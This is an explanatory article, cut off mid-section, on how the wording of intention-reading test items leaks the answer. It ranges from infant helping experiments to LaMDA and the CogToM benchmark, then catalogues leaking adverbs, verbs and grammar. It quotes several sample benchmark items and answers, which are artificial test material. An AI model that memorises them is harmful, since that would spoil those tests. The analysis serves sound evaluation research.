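# Intent leakage in written scenarios that test whether machines can read intentions

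## What does an intention-reading test measure, and how can its wording give the answer away?

An intention-reading test presents someone acting and checks whether an observer can work out what that person is trying to do. Developmental psychologists use such tests with infants and apes, who watch a live actor or a film. Researchers now give similar tests to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often as a short written scenario followed by a question. Many ordinary words for actions imply what the actor meant. "Dropped" suggests an accident, "threw" suggests a purpose, and "by mistake" states outright that the act was unintended. A model given such wording can answer correctly without working anything out from the behaviour. Intent leakage is wording in a test item that gives away the intention the reader should have had to infer.

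### The helping experiment

A classic experiment with infants shows how such a test works and where intent starts to leak. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) tested whether children who can barely talk will help an adult they have just met. They showed 24 infants, all 18 months old, a man who ran into trouble in ten different tasks. In some tasks he couldn't reach an object, as when he stretched in vain for a marker that had fallen to the floor. In others an obstacle stopped him, as when he bumped into a cabinet's closed doors with his arms full of magazines. Sometimes he got the wrong result, as when a book slid off the stack he was building. Sometimes he used the wrong means, as when he groped through a small hole for a spoon that had fallen into a box, although the box had a flap in its side.

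Every task also had a control version in which nothing was wrong. Depending on the task, the man threw the marker on the floor, bumped into the cabinet while lifting the magazines onto it, put the book down beside the stack, or tossed the spoon into the box. Each infant did all ten tasks, five with the problem (the experimental condition) and five without it (the control condition), so for any given task 12 infants saw the problem and 12 saw the control.

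The man also followed a fixed schedule. For the first ten seconds after the problem arose, he looked only at the object. From the eleventh second he looked back and forth between the object and the child, and from the twenty-first he also mentioned the problem aloud ("My marker!"). He never asked for help, and he never rewarded or praised the child for helping. In the control version, he looked at the object with a neutral face for 20 seconds.

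In six of the ten tasks, the infants did the helpful thing significantly more often when there was a problem than when there was none. The six included at least one task of each kind, among them the marker task and one in which a clothespin fell while the man was hanging up towels. In the other four, the two conditions did not differ reliably. Of the 24 infants, 22 helped at least once, and they took 5.2 seconds on average. Most of the help was not a response to anything like a request, since 84% of the helping acts came within the first ten seconds, before the man had looked at the child or spoken.

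Warneken and Tomasello gave much the same tasks to three young chimpanzees that humans had raised all their lives. In the tasks with out-of-reach objects, each chimpanzee had up to 13 chances to fetch something in each condition. When the human was reaching for the object, Alex fetched it 5 times, Alexandra 10 times and Annet 9 times. In the control condition, Alexandra fetched it 3 times and the other two never did. The chimpanzees did not help reliably in the tasks involving obstacles, wrong results or wrong means, even after the experimenters added two tasks that made the problem more obvious. Warneken and Tomasello's explanation is that an arm stretched out towards an object makes both the goal and the way to help easy to see.

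### What the control rules out

Without the control versions, the fact that 22 of 24 infants helped would be weak evidence that they read intentions, because small children like picking things up. Warneken and Tomasello explain in *Varieties of altruism in children and chimpanzees* (2009) that the deliberate throw controls for a general tendency to fetch objects that have just hit the floor. Classic studies of toddlers who joined in with cleaning up or mending a toy had no such comparison, so they could not rule out that the children were simply enjoying themselves. An infant who hands back everything that falls is not reading intentions. This is indiscriminate helping, which means offering help whether or not the other person has an unmet goal.

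The general remedy is a matched control, a second version of an item that changes the intention and the correct response but as little else as possible. The marker ends up on the floor in both versions, but the right response is to hand it back if it was dropped and to leave it alone if it was thrown.

The paired versions in the original experiment were closely but not perfectly matched, because they differed in several ways at once. In the fuller description of the same tasks in *Helping and Cooperation at 14 Months of Age* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2007), the man who throws the clothespin also does not reach for it. An infant could therefore have responded to the straining arm without considering how the clothespin got to the floor. That would still count as reading a goal, but it is easier than telling an accident from a deliberate act. Paulus (2019), in *Is young children's helping affected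 by helpees' need?*, raised a further doubt. He put a person who needed help and a person who did not in front of the child at the same time. Of his 101 children, only the three-and-a-half-year-olds favoured the person who needed help; the one-and-a-half-year-olds did not. How much an 18-month-old understands in these situations is therefore open to argument, but the logic of the paired versions still holds and applies to any other candidate, including a machine.

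### What counts as an intention

An intention is what an agent is trying to bring about by acting. It differs from the outcome, since a marker can land on the same spot on the floor whether or not anyone meant it to. People distinguish the two even when an intended outcome happens by accident. Malle and Nelson (2003), in *Judging Mens Rea*, describe a story in which a woman plans to annoy a colleague by telephoning at six in the morning. In one version she makes the call. In the other she dials her mother, but a switchboard error connects her to the colleague. On a blame scale from 0 to 7, students gave the deliberate call an average of 5.7 and the misrouted one 1.5. They blamed the plan itself almost equally in the two versions, at 5.3 and 4.9.

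An intention also differs from a motive. A man who throws a marker on the floor may do it out of irritation or to amuse a child, but in both cases he intends it to land there. Anscombe, in the second edition of *Intention* (1963), a founding text of the modern philosophy of action, calls motive the wider notion. Intending also differs from wanting. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, found that people separate the two by what the attitude is about, whether it came out of reasoning, and whether the person is committed to it. People can want world peace, or want somebody else to do the shopping, but what they intend is nearly always an action of their own. In sentences that Malle and Knobe drew from a press database, what people intended, planned or decided concerned their own conduct in 98% of cases, compared with 63% for what they wanted, wished or hoped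 for.

Expecting an outcome is also different from intending it. Malle and Nelson point out that a dentist knows the treatment will hurt, but most people would hesitate to say that she intends the pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a man who is paid to pump water into a house and carries on after he realises that the water is poisoned. According to the entry, he foresees the harm without intending it but still poisons the inhabitants intentionally, so a person can do something intentionally without intending it. A test writer who treats "intentionally" and "intends" as interchangeable may write an item that has no agreed answer.

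Malle and Nelson have an even stricter account, in which only actions can be intended, and consequences are things an agent desires and acts to produce. A test of this kind can still use the looser sense, in which a man can intend that a marker be on the floor, as long as outcomes he only foresees don't count as intended.

### Evidence and stipulation

Courts have to decide what people intended without being able to observe it directly. Under the Queensland Courts' model jury direction *Intention*, jurors may infer what a defendant intended from the circumstances and from his conduct before, during and after the act. They may also consider whatever he said about his intention. An inferred intention is one that an observer must work out from behaviour and circumstances, while a stated intention is one that somebody names outright, as in "on purpose" or "she wanted to".

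Many written tests of intention-reading consist of vignettes. Aguinis and Bradley (2014), in *Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies*, adopt a definition of the vignette as "a short, carefully constructed description of a person, object, or situation". They also allow for images and video, but in the testing of language models the word mostly means a short written scenario followed by a question or a request to respond. Readers usually take the narrator's word in such a scenario, so when the narrator writes that a man dropped his marker accidentally, the accident is true by stipulation. In court, by contrast, a statement of intention is only evidence, since defendants lie and forget.

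### Where the marker task leaks

The infants saw a hand, a marker, a floor, an arm and a face. Readers of the published article get a table of example problems, where Warneken and Tomasello write that the adult "accidentally drops" the marker in one condition and "intentionally throws" it in the other. Each phrase gives away the answer in both its adverb and its verb. The experimental description also includes "unsuccessfully reaches for it", which reveals the adult's goal and his failure to achieve it.

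The wording in the other rows also gives the intention away. The man "wants to" put magazines into the cabinet. He is "ignorant of" the flap, which describes his beliefs. The book "slips", a verb that signals an accident even without an adverb. Each of these is an intent cue, a word or phrase that carries information about the intention apart from the behaviour described.

The article's wording suits its readers, who need to know which script the actor followed, and an adverb is the shortest way to tell them. The man let go of the marker on purpose every time, and "accidentally" describes the part he was playing. The wording becomes a problem when someone copies the description into a prompt, the text given to a language model, because the prompt then contains the experimenters' interpretation of the scene, which the infants had to supply for themselves.

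The captions of the original films can also give away the intention. On the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Study videos* page, the clip labelled as the clothespin task has a caption in which the adult "accidentally drops a marker on the floor". Anyone who wrote a scenario from that caption without watching the clip would copy the word "accidentally" and quite possibly the wrong object.

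Even researchers' own descriptions of a task don't have to leak the intention. For the control version of a task with paper balls, Warneken and Tomasello write in their 2007 article that the experimenter took up the three balls next to him and put them back on the table, with no word for a mental state or a purpose. The same article shows that the live sessions also had cues. When the spoon fell into the box, the man said "Oops!", and when he threw it in, he used a playful tone. But a child who used that tone was using something the man did, and people outside laboratories give similar cues, without a narrator to describe what they do.

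A matched control catches the helper who always helps, but it does not correct for leakage. Suppose we score a responder by how often it offers help after the drop minus how often it offers help after the throw, where 1 means always and 0 means never. Three idealised responders would then score as follows.

| Responder | Difference if the text contains "accidentally" and "intentionally" | Difference if the text reports only movements |
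|---|---|---|
| Offers help whatever happens | 0 | 0 |
| Goes by the adverb alone | 1 | 0 |
| Infers the intention from behaviour | 1 | 1 |

When the scenarios include the adverbs, the test cannot distinguish the second responder from the third, and adding more items of the same kind would not help. A failure on such a test is easier to interpret than a success. For example, Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Machines and Children*, gave a text version of the helping experiment to LaMDA, an early Google language model. LaMDA sometimes offered help even after an intentional drop, which is some evidence that it helped indiscriminately.

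### What a language model has to go on

A language model in a text-only test receives only the text, with no picture of an arm or sound of a voice. Software first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, as Microsoft's *Understanding tokens* explains, and the model works on the resulting sequence. The word "accidentally" is part of that input, just like "marker" and "floor", so the model is given the fact that the infant has to infer.

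A leaky item still measures knowledge of language and ordinary social life. To answer it, a model has to know what "accidentally" means and that people who lose hold of something by accident usually want it back. A system without this knowledge would make a poor assistant. But the item doesn't require the model to infer a person's purpose from their conduct, so a good score is weak evidence either for or against that ability. The model may be able to draw the inference but never had to.

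### Why an assistant needs the inference

The difference matters in practice for software that must decide, unasked, whether a person wants help. Such an assistant may have a fragment of what the user wrote or a record of what happened on the screen, but usually no sentence stating that the user is stuck. It can interrupt people who are fine or ignore people who need help. In *PASK* (2026), a study of assistants that offer help on their own initiative, many models were good at helping or at staying silent but not at both. When users did need something, scores ranged from 18.8 for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 83.3 for Gemini-3-Flash, although the needs were simple.

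One false alarm in *ProAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark built from real computer use, is much like the behaviour of the infant who returns everything that falls. The user had several browser tabs open, including one about Google's Gemini, and needed no help. Asked for an immediate answer, the model correctly answered that no help was needed. When it reasoned step by step, it inferred that the user might be doing research, then that research might call for assistance, and it recommended help. Nothing in the record of the user's behaviour supported the second inference.

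Misses are common too. In *GUIDE* (2026), which tests whether models can tell when people working in on-screen software need help, every model except Gemini-2.5-Pro found fewer than 37% of the cases of real need. When the researchers told the models what state the user was in, such as exploring or showing signs of frustration, all of them improved. GPT-4o gained 42.46 points on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both false alarms and misses. Newer models may well do better unaided. Telling a model the user's state does the same thing as adding "accidentally" to the marker story, and a test that included those labels would have overstated GPT-4o's own ability to detect the need for help by about 42 points.

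## What happened when infant experiments were rewritten as text for language models?

Kosoy and colleagues tested whether a system that had learned only from text would respond to classic developmental psychology experiments as a child does. They rewrote twelve tasks as prompts for a 137-billion-parameter version of LaMDA, which was not Google's latest version at the time. Eleven tasks came from research with children, and the twelfth was a set of variations that the psychologist Tomer Ullman had devised for language models. The tasks covered hidden objects, false beliefs, social understanding, and cause and effect, and they included Warneken and Tomasello's helping experiment.

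Kosoy and colleagues rewrote infant experiments as text prompts for the language model LaMDA. They copied the experimenters' spoken words from the published study and described anything the children had watched, such as a puppet show. If the original experiment measured how long an infant looked, they asked LaMDA which thing it preferred. They also changed names, objects and colours, because LaMDA's answers in pilot runs had cited the original papers. For example, the Sally-Anne task, a famous test of whether children understand that someone can be wrong about where a toy is, became the Rose-Eliza task. They ran each prompt ten times and averaged the scores.

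Responses received no marks if they were neither appropriate nor childlike, half marks if they were partly similar to a child's, and full marks if they matched children's answers on every prompt, including the controls. The article contains two sets of results, one scored out of 10 and the other out of 5. LaMDA averaged 8.8 out of 10 and 4.28 out of 5 on the helping task with an object out of reach, and 6.6 out of 10 and 3.62 out of 5 on the task with a physical obstacle.

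These look like good marks, and they helped make social understanding LaMDA's best domain by far, at 8.47 out of 10. It scored 1.79 on causal reasoning and averaged about 5 on early object and action understanding and on theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions and use them to make predictions. Kosoy and colleagues suggested that people may pick up the core of social understanding through language. But LaMDA had offered help after intentional drops, and they reported that it also had trouble recognising when somebody did not need help.

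### Why one average hides the result

The helping experiment is designed to compare two conditions, but a single average merges them. LaMDA's strongest result, 8.47 for social understanding, is the mean of three scores, two of which come from the helping tasks. In those tasks, LaMDA sometimes missed the difference between the two conditions.

The averages don't show how often LaMDA offered unneeded help. Kosoy and colleagues gave a score of 0 for a failed control question, but the article doesn't make clear whether the deliberate drop counted as one. The average for the obstacle task was 6.6. If LaMDA always helped when the problem was real, and a run with an unneeded offer of help still earned half marks, three perfect runs and seven of these would average 6.5. If such a run earned 0 instead, seven perfect runs and three of these would average 7.0. The published figure lies between the two,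 so LaMDA might have offered unneeded help in roughly three runs out of ten or in roughly seven.

As in the marker example, subtracting the rate of helping in the control (*c*) from the rate when help is needed (*h*) keeps the conditions apart. Call the difference discrimination:

*D* = *h* − *c*

It runs from −1 to 1. Below 0, the responder helps more often in the control than when help is needed.

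Suppose a test has 20 scenarios, ten in which a man drops his marker by accident and ten in which he throws it down. A model that always offers help gets the ten accidents right and the ten throws wrong. Its accuracy is 50% even though it doesn't distinguish accidents from throws. Its discrimination, the rate at which it helps after accidents minus the rate at which it helps after throws, is 1 − 1 = 0. A model that never offers help also has an accuracy of 50% and a discrimination of 0.

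On a balanced set like this one, accuracy is (1 + *D*)/2, so each can be calculated from the other. This formula doesn't hold for an unbalanced set. If 16 of the 20 scenarios were accidents, the model that always helps would be right 80% of the time, even though its discrimination would still be 0. A high rate of helping can mislead in the same way. Of Warneken and Tomasello's chimpanzees, Alexandra fetched the out-of-reach object most often, but she also fetched it in the control. If each chimpanzee had 13 chances per condition, her discrimination was 0.54, lower than Annet's 0.69.

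Discrimination can also mislead, because models that behave very differently can get the same score. A model that helps in every accident and in 60% of the controls scores 0.4, as does a model that helps in 40% of the accidents and in none of the controls. The first often gives unneeded help and the second fails to help in most accidents, so a report should give *h* and *c* as well as the difference.

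The rewriting may have raised LaMDA's rate of unneeded help. An infant who sees no problem can stay put, but Kosoy and colleagues wrote their tasks as turns in a conversation with LaMDA, and a chatbot normally replies. When the topic is an object on the floor, offering to pick it up is an obvious reply, whoever put it there. A fairer text version would include doing nothing as an explicit choice.

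### Did the LaMDA prompts leak?

LaMDA's scores on other tasks give some reason to wonder about the wording. It got a perfect 10 on a task where one character helps another towards a goal, a third gets in the way, and the question is whether it would rather engage with the helper or the hinderer. It got only 3.0 on a task that infants as young as five months can do, where an actor keeps reaching for one of two objects, the objects swap places, and the question is where the actor will reach next.

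Kosoy and colleagues attribute differences of this kind to where the knowledge comes from. A preference for helpers is common in human writing, while an understanding of objects and actions may need visual experience. They may well be right, but the wording of the scenarios could also produce such differences. Infants have to work out from the puppets' movements that one of them is helping. Anyone who puts the scene into words will be tempted to write "helps" and "blocks", and those verbs already contain the judgement, whereas a list of reaches doesn't include the goal behind them.

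Whether the prompts leaked intent depends on their wording, which Kosoy and colleagues put in a separate online document, not in the article. Their summary of the helping task mentions an actor who comes to an outcome "intentionally vs unintentionally", but that phrase describes the design, and LaMDA may not have received the same words.

### Three intention tasks from a larger benchmark

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a later and much larger test, includes the wording of sample items. Tong, Yue and colleagues adapted or invented its 46 theory-of-mind tasks, which have 8,513 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. They tested 22 models released from July 2023 to late 2025, including GPT-5.1. Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25%. The models had to reply with only a letter and no reasoning, and they answered each question five times with the options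 in different orders. The Llama-2 models of 2023 scored between 45% and 55% overall, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored above 80%.

For nearly all the tasks, Tong and colleagues wrote a handful of examples and had GPT-5.1 generate more on the same pattern. Trained graduate students then checked the answers and the quality of the questions. If an example contains a sentence that gives away the intention, the leak can spread through the whole task, because a model imitating the example is likely to imitate that sentence too. The researchers have released the data, so anyone can count how often that happened.

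Seven of the 46 tasks deal only with intention. In three of these, the intention ranges from one that the text practically states to one that the reader has to work out.

One task is a text version of Andrew Meltzoff's experiment in which infants watch an adult try and fail to do something. In the sample item, Kazuha stands in front of some bamboo with a sword, swings, narrowly misses and scratches a passing cat. The next sentence says that Kazuha "believes that he did not achieve his goal". The question is how the reader could achieve the goal for him, and the correct answer is to cut the bamboo with an axe. The wrong answers are to crack a whip, kill the cat or perform a sword dance.

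The added sentence establishes that Kazuha had a goal and that nothing he had just done fulfilled it, though it doesn't name the goal. That counts against the noise, the wounded cat and the mere swinging of the sword, and leaves the bamboo. "Narrowly missing" also suggests the bamboo, since people usually speak of missing something that was a target. Without the added sentence, the item might have no single right answer, because a man swinging a sword near bamboo could just be practising. The reader also has to separate the goal from the means, as the right answer replaces the sword with an axe. So the item still requires some inference, though much less than the infants had to make.

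The Accomplice task requires less inference. James forgets to take his painting home from a school exhibition. Nick, who is cleaning the room, puts it in the waste bin because he "mistakenly thought" someone had abandoned it. Ella knows whose painting it is but says nothing, because she doesn't want James's work to be more popular than hers. When asked why Nick did this, the model should choose the option in which he "mistakenly believed" that the work was abandoned. It can do so by matching words, since the other three options are that he lacks interest in painting, prefers a clean room or wants to finish quickly, and none of these appears in the story. The question about Ella requires one more step, from not wanting James to be more popular to being jealous of his talent, but the narrator has already given her reason for keeping quiet.

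The Harmful Intention task works differently. A doctor asks Xiao Wang to add a "supplementary fluid" to a patient's infusion bottle, and each answer option continues the story. The reader must pick the one in which the intention and the outcome differ in harmfulness. In the correct option, the fluid is harmless saline, but Xiao Wang reads a label that warns of a fatal overdose, adds the fluid anyway, and the patient's condition stabilises. No adverb or verb marks the intention, so the reader has to infer from the label what Xiao Wang believed, and from that what he meant to do.

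| Task | Questions | What the sample item gives the reader | Questions on which two annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed action | 105 | The agent had a goal and thinks he missed it | 95.79% |
| Accomplice | 182 | Nick's mistake and Ella's reason, both stated | 98.82% |
| Harmful Intention | 186 | The label that the agent read | 92.94% |

If leakage makes items easier, models should do worst on Harmful Intention. That is the intention task on which Tong and colleagues report a marked drop in performance. They chart accuracy for each task but don't print figures for these three, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction fits the prediction.

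Leakage may not explain the whole gap, though, because the tasks differ in many other ways. In the failed-action and Accomplice items, the story comes first and the options are possible answers to it. In Harmful Intention, most of the story is inside the options. The model has to judge the intention and the outcome in each case, compare the two, and then compare the cases, all without writing down any reasoning. That is hard even when each intention is obvious. The human annotators also agreed least often on this task, although they still agreed on more than nine questions in ten.

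The Harmful Intention item can also be solved with a shortcut. A model could ignore Xiao Wang and check only whether the label sounds as bad as the outcome. The question requires a mismatch between intention and outcome, and "fatal overdose" beside a patient who stabilises is one. The same check solves the companion question, in which the intention and the outcome have to agree.

A separate problem is that the answer key equates expecting harm with intending it. According to the published explanation, Xiao Wang wanted to make the patient worse, but the story shows only that he had reason to expect it. He might have trusted the doctor over the label, or added the fluid without caring what happened, like the man who keeps pumping water after he learns that it is poisoned. A model could therefore lose marks for distinguishing expectation from intention.

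A clean test of leakage would change only the sentence that gives the intention away and keep the rest of the story, the question and the options fixed, which a comparison between these three tasks cannot do.

### Why failure tells more than success

Leaky items are still worth something, because a wrong answer on one of them can be informative even when a right answer is not.

A model could score well because it infers intentions from behaviour or because it only reads the cue words. On a leaky item, both kinds of model might answer correctly 95% of the time, so a correct answer gives no reason to prefer either explanation. On an item with four options and no cues, the model that only reads cues has to guess, and it is right 25% of the time. If the model that infers intentions is still right 95% of the time, it is 3.8 times as likely to give a correct answer, and about 55 times as likely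 to give three in a row on independent items.

A model can get a leaky item right either by reading the cue or by working out the answer from what the agent did. If it gets the item wrong, and the answer key is sound and the model understood the question, then it did not use even an intention that the narrator had stated. It might still have succeeded with different phrasing or some room to reason.

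One of the infant experiments that Tong and colleagues turned into text has failures of this kind, although it concerns a desire rather than an intention. In the sample item, Ayaka tastes a carrot, some broccoli and a cookie. She grimaces at the carrot and the cookie and says they are bad, but smiles at the broccoli and calls it delicious. Then she holds out her hand and asks for more. The model plays someone who loves cookies and dislikes broccoli, and has to say which food it would hand her.

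Ayaka stated her preference very clearly, and the two annotators agreed on every question in this task, but the 22 models averaged only about 60%. Llama-2-7B scored below 20%, and Qwen-7B-Chat scored 5%, far worse than guessing. A model that is wrong so consistently is probably following some rule, most likely handing over the food that it supposedly likes itself. The answer format is unlikely to be the problem, because Qwen-7B-Chat scored 71% on a task about hidden emotions. The failures show that some models did not use a preference stated aloud, but success on this task shows little more than an ability to use the word "delicious" as a clue.

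By the same reasoning, part of the LaMDA result is still informative, whatever the prompts contained. LaMDA sometimes offered help when the agent had dropped the object on purpose, which is evidence against selective helping. If the prompts included the agent's intention, LaMDA failed to act on it in those cases. If they described only movements, it either failed to infer the intention or inferred it and offered help anyway. Its offers of help after accidents are much weaker evidence of selective helping, since a model that always offers help would have made them too.

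### Later versions

LaMDA's behaviour in 2023 doesn't settle what a current model would do. No one appears to have published a rerun of the dropped-object task, with its deliberate control, on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work tests for unneeded help in other settings. *PASK* and *ProAgentBench* tested for it in assistance for computer users, and *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) tests for it in teaching. In its benchmark, INT-BENCH, a model plays a teacher who follows a simulated student's reasoning and decides whether to step in, when, and with how much help.

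This design lets the teacher stay silent while the student thinks, an option the LaMDA conversation lacked. The clues also come from the student rather than a narrator. If she writes that she is lost, a model that uses her words is doing what a human teacher would do. But the task tests whether a model can tell if somebody is stuck or merely thinking. A model could do that well and still be unable to tell whether someone dropped a marker by accident or threw it on purpose.

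*Jev-ToM* (2026) reuses questions from Tong and colleagues' benchmark in a new evaluation and groups goals, desires and intentions into one category to compare results across sources. A score for that category could combine answers to the questions about Ayaka's delicious broccoli, Nick's stated mistake and Xiao Wang's label, and a model could raise it by improving on any one of them.

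## Which words and sentences reveal an intention?

Some cues leave no doubt about a character's intention, like "mistakenly thought" in the story of Nick and the painting, and others only hint at it, like Kazuha's "narrowly missing". They range from obvious adverbs to which noun comes first, and test writers are more likely to miss the subtle ones. One example can illustrate most of these cues. Mara puts salt in Tom's coffee, either to spoil it or because she mistakes the salt for sugar.

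### Cues that name an intention, a goal or a belief

"Mara put salt in Tom's coffee on purpose" and "Mara put salt in Tom's coffee by mistake" differ only in the final phrase, which states the answer to a question about whether she meant to do it. "Deliberately", "inadvertently" and "meant to" work in the same way. Adverbs of manner reveal intention less directly. People stack plates carefully and knock them over clumsily, hardly ever the reverse, so a reader who sees "carefully" can infer that the stacking was deliberate.

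Verbs of wanting and trying state the goal, as in "Mara wanted to spoil Tom's coffee" or "wanted to sweeten" it. "Tried to sweeten" usually also implies that she failed. A purpose clause ties the goal to an action, as in "Mara opened the jar in order to spoil the coffee". Writers often shorten "in order to" to "to", which makes the cue easy to miss. "Mara stood up to close the window" states a purpose, whereas "Mara stood up and closed the window" gives only a sequence of actions. The preposition "for" can also reveal a goal, as in "he reached for a marker". If the text says only that his hand moved towards the marker, he may just be stretching.

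Statements of belief reveal intentions less directly. Neither "Thinking it was sugar, Mara put salt in Tom's coffee" nor "Knowing it was salt, Mara put it in Tom's coffee" contains a word for an intention. Because readers assume that people sweeten coffee and don't salt it, the first sentence leaves almost no room for malice. The second is more ambiguous, since Tom might like his coffee that way. In a 1997 experiment described in Eisenkoeck's (2019) thesis on judgements of intention, Malle and Knobe told people about Frank, who bumps into a blue BMW. They varied whether Frank knew that the car was George's, whether he was aware of hitting it, and whether he liked or hated George. These details changed the judgements drastically, and people hardly ever called the act intentional if the agent had no relevant belief or no desire for the outcome.

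### Verbs with a purpose in their meaning

"Mara poured coffee on the tablecloth" suggests a purpose and "Mara spilled coffee on the tablecloth" suggests an accident, even without an adverb. "Throw" and "drop" differ in the same way, as do "murder" and "kill", but some of these verbs indicate intention or accident more strongly than others. Adding the opposite adverb shows how strongly, depending on whether the sentence still makes sense. "She murdered him by accident" contradicts itself, at least in everyday English, so intention is part of what "murder" means. "She spilled the coffee on purpose" is unusual but makes sense, so "spill" only makes an accident likely. "Kill" sounds natural with either adverb.

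Linguists have a finer scale. David Dowty argued in 1991 that how much a participant counts as the agent of a verb depends on properties such as causing a change, being aware, and taking part by choice. *Semantic Proto-Roles* (Reisinger, Rudinger and colleagues, 2015) turned these properties into questions that people without training in linguistics can answer. An annotator rates how likely it is, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), that a participant in a sentence caused the event, was aware of being involved, "chose to be involved", and so on. The ratings cover more than 9,000 participants in nearly 5,000 uses of verbs. One annotator produced all of them, after agreeing moderately well with five others in a pilot (an average kappa of 0.576, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

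Three sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* show what the ratings pick up. In each, the annotator rated the subject of "kill".

| Sentence | Caused it | Was aware | Chose to be involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was untrained and, in one botched job killed a client. | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| The antibody then kills the cell. | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| An assassin in Colombia killed a federal judge on a Medellin street. | 5 | 5 | 5 |

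All three sentences have the same verb and the same rating for causing the death. They differ in the surrounding words, which include "assassin" in one and "botched" in another. A test writer who replaces "murdered" with "killed" but keeps "assassin" has removed very little of what reveals the intention.

Grading a verb by itself requires nouns that carry no information. In 2006, the psycholinguist Edward Kako replaced the nouns with made-up words and asked, for example, how likely it was that "the dax" moved. Reisinger and colleagues repeated this with 16 online participants and 12 verbs, and again found that people credit grammatical subjects with more choice and awareness than objects. The method would suit intention tests well. If people think the dax chose to be involved in "The dax poured the wug" but not in "The dax spilled the wug", they are inferring the intention from the verb.

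An older scheme from social psychology, Gün Semin and Klaus Fiedler's linguistic category model (1988), sorts the words people use about one another by how far they go beyond what an onlooker could see. The lowest category contains descriptive action verbs such as "kick" and "phone", which name a single act with a fixed physical feature (a foot, a telephone). Interpretive action verbs such as "help" and "cheat" cover many different movements and classify what those movements amounted to. State verbs such as "hate" name a lasting mental state, and adjectives such as "spiteful" describe the person in general. Researchers commonly score the four categories from 1 to 4 and average the scores over a text. An account of a puppet show would score higher if one puppet "helps" another than if it "pushes" the other up a slope.

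But the model ranks verbs by how abstract they are, not by whether they imply intention. "Throw" and "drop" both name a single visible act, so both would count as descriptive, even though the choice between them reveals the intention in the marker task. The question about choosing to be involved should separate them, but it also has a limit, since a person can choose to take part in something without intending the outcome.

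### Reactions

"'Oops,' said Mara, and put down the spoon" suggests an accident, while "Mara put down the spoon and grinned at Ben" suggests she acted on purpose. People rarely say "oops" except after a mishap. An apology is weaker evidence of an accident, because people also apologise for things they did on purpose.

Reactions are harder to classify than the other cues because they are behaviour, like the man's "Oops!" in the helping experiment. An "oops" is fair evidence in a written item that tests whether a model can use everything a person does. But if the item tests whether a model can tell a slip from a throw by the movement, the "oops" lets the model answer without considering the movement.

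### Grammar

"She broke the vase" and "The vase broke" can describe the same mishap. Linguists call the first sentence agentive, because its subject is the person who broke the vase, and the second non-agentive. Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, tested whether the difference affects blame. They gave 236 Stanford students a story in which Mrs Smith gets up from a restaurant table and starts a fire. In one version "she flopped her napkin" on a candle and "toppled the candle"; in the other "her napkin flopped" and "the candle toppled". Both versions used the same nouns, verbs and adjectives. Readers of the agentive version blamed her more (4.83 against 4.01 on a scale from 1 to 7) and wanted her to pay more of the $1,500 damage ($935 against $689).

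In a second study, 179 students also learned how much blame an independent panel had given Mrs Smith. The agentive wording still cost her $153 more on average, so blame did not fully explain the wording's effect on the payment. The third study used an event that almost everyone knew, the 2004 Super Bowl show at which Justin Timberlake pulled away part of Janet Jackson's costume. Among 589 online participants, those who read that he "tore part of the bodice" gave him 38.8% of the blame and attributed 33.9% to chance. Those who read that "part of the bodice tore" gave him 30.5% and attributed 42.9% to chance. The effect was much the same whether people only read the account or also watched a video of the moment, before or after reading.

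However, people may have blamed Mrs Smith more because the agentive version gave her a larger part in causing the fire, without thinking that she meant to start it. The closest these experiments come to measuring whether people judged an event to be an accident is the share of blame they assigned to chance in the third study.

*Syntactic Biases in Intentionality Judgments* (Strickland, Fischer and colleagues, 2011) directly tested whether sentence structure affects judgments of intention. It used events that take two willing people. If Frank exchanged products with Steven, then Steven also exchanged products with Frank, and neither did so more intentionally than the other. Yet when 1,000 online participants each rated how intentionally one person in one such sentence had acted, on a scale from 1 to 7, the grammatical subject averaged 5.63 and the person after "with" (or the equivalent preposition)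 averaged 5.01. Word order doesn't explain the difference, because the two men got nearly the same rating in sentences like "Frank and Steven exchanged books."

The bias shrinks when people think about it. In a second experiment, 45 participants first rated subjects 1.22 points higher, then accepted that the sentences were reversible. Once they had considered the logic, the gap fell to 0.38. *Syntax and intentionality*, a later article by Strickland, Fisher and colleagues (2014), likewise reports that people were more likely to see subjects as acting intentionally when they had to answer fast. These results suggest that grammar has a mild influence on judgments of intention, which a careful reader can resist.

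Not every reported effect of grammar has been replicated. In 2011 William Hart and Dolores Albarracín reported that people saw more criminal intent in a man who "was firing gun shots" than in one who "fired" them. Twelve independent attempts to repeat the experiment, summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication report looks at verbal aspect effects on perceived intent*, found no evidence of this. *A Comment on Eerland et al. (2016)* replies that the effect may depend on who takes part. Until someone shows that it does, test writers have more important concerns than verb tense and aspect.

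Fausey and Boroditsky's result has replicated better, at least in English. *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) successfully repeated the first two studies with Americans. With Croatian students and a Croatian text, it found a smaller effect on blame and none on the payment. This matters for tests in more than one language, because a translation can add or remove a cue. Fausey and Boroditsky mention a Californian case in which a Spanish-speaking defendant said "se me cayó", roughly "it happened to me that she fell", and the court heard "I dropped her".

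This small difference matters to readers partly because it is evidence of whether the writer thinks the outcome was intentional. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, participants watched an event and then described it in their own words, and those who thought the outcome intentional were more likely to choose agentive verbs. So a reader has some reason to take "she broke the vase" as a faint sign of purpose, and a writer who knows the answer to a test item will tend to leak it without meaning to.

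### Details, and the lack of them

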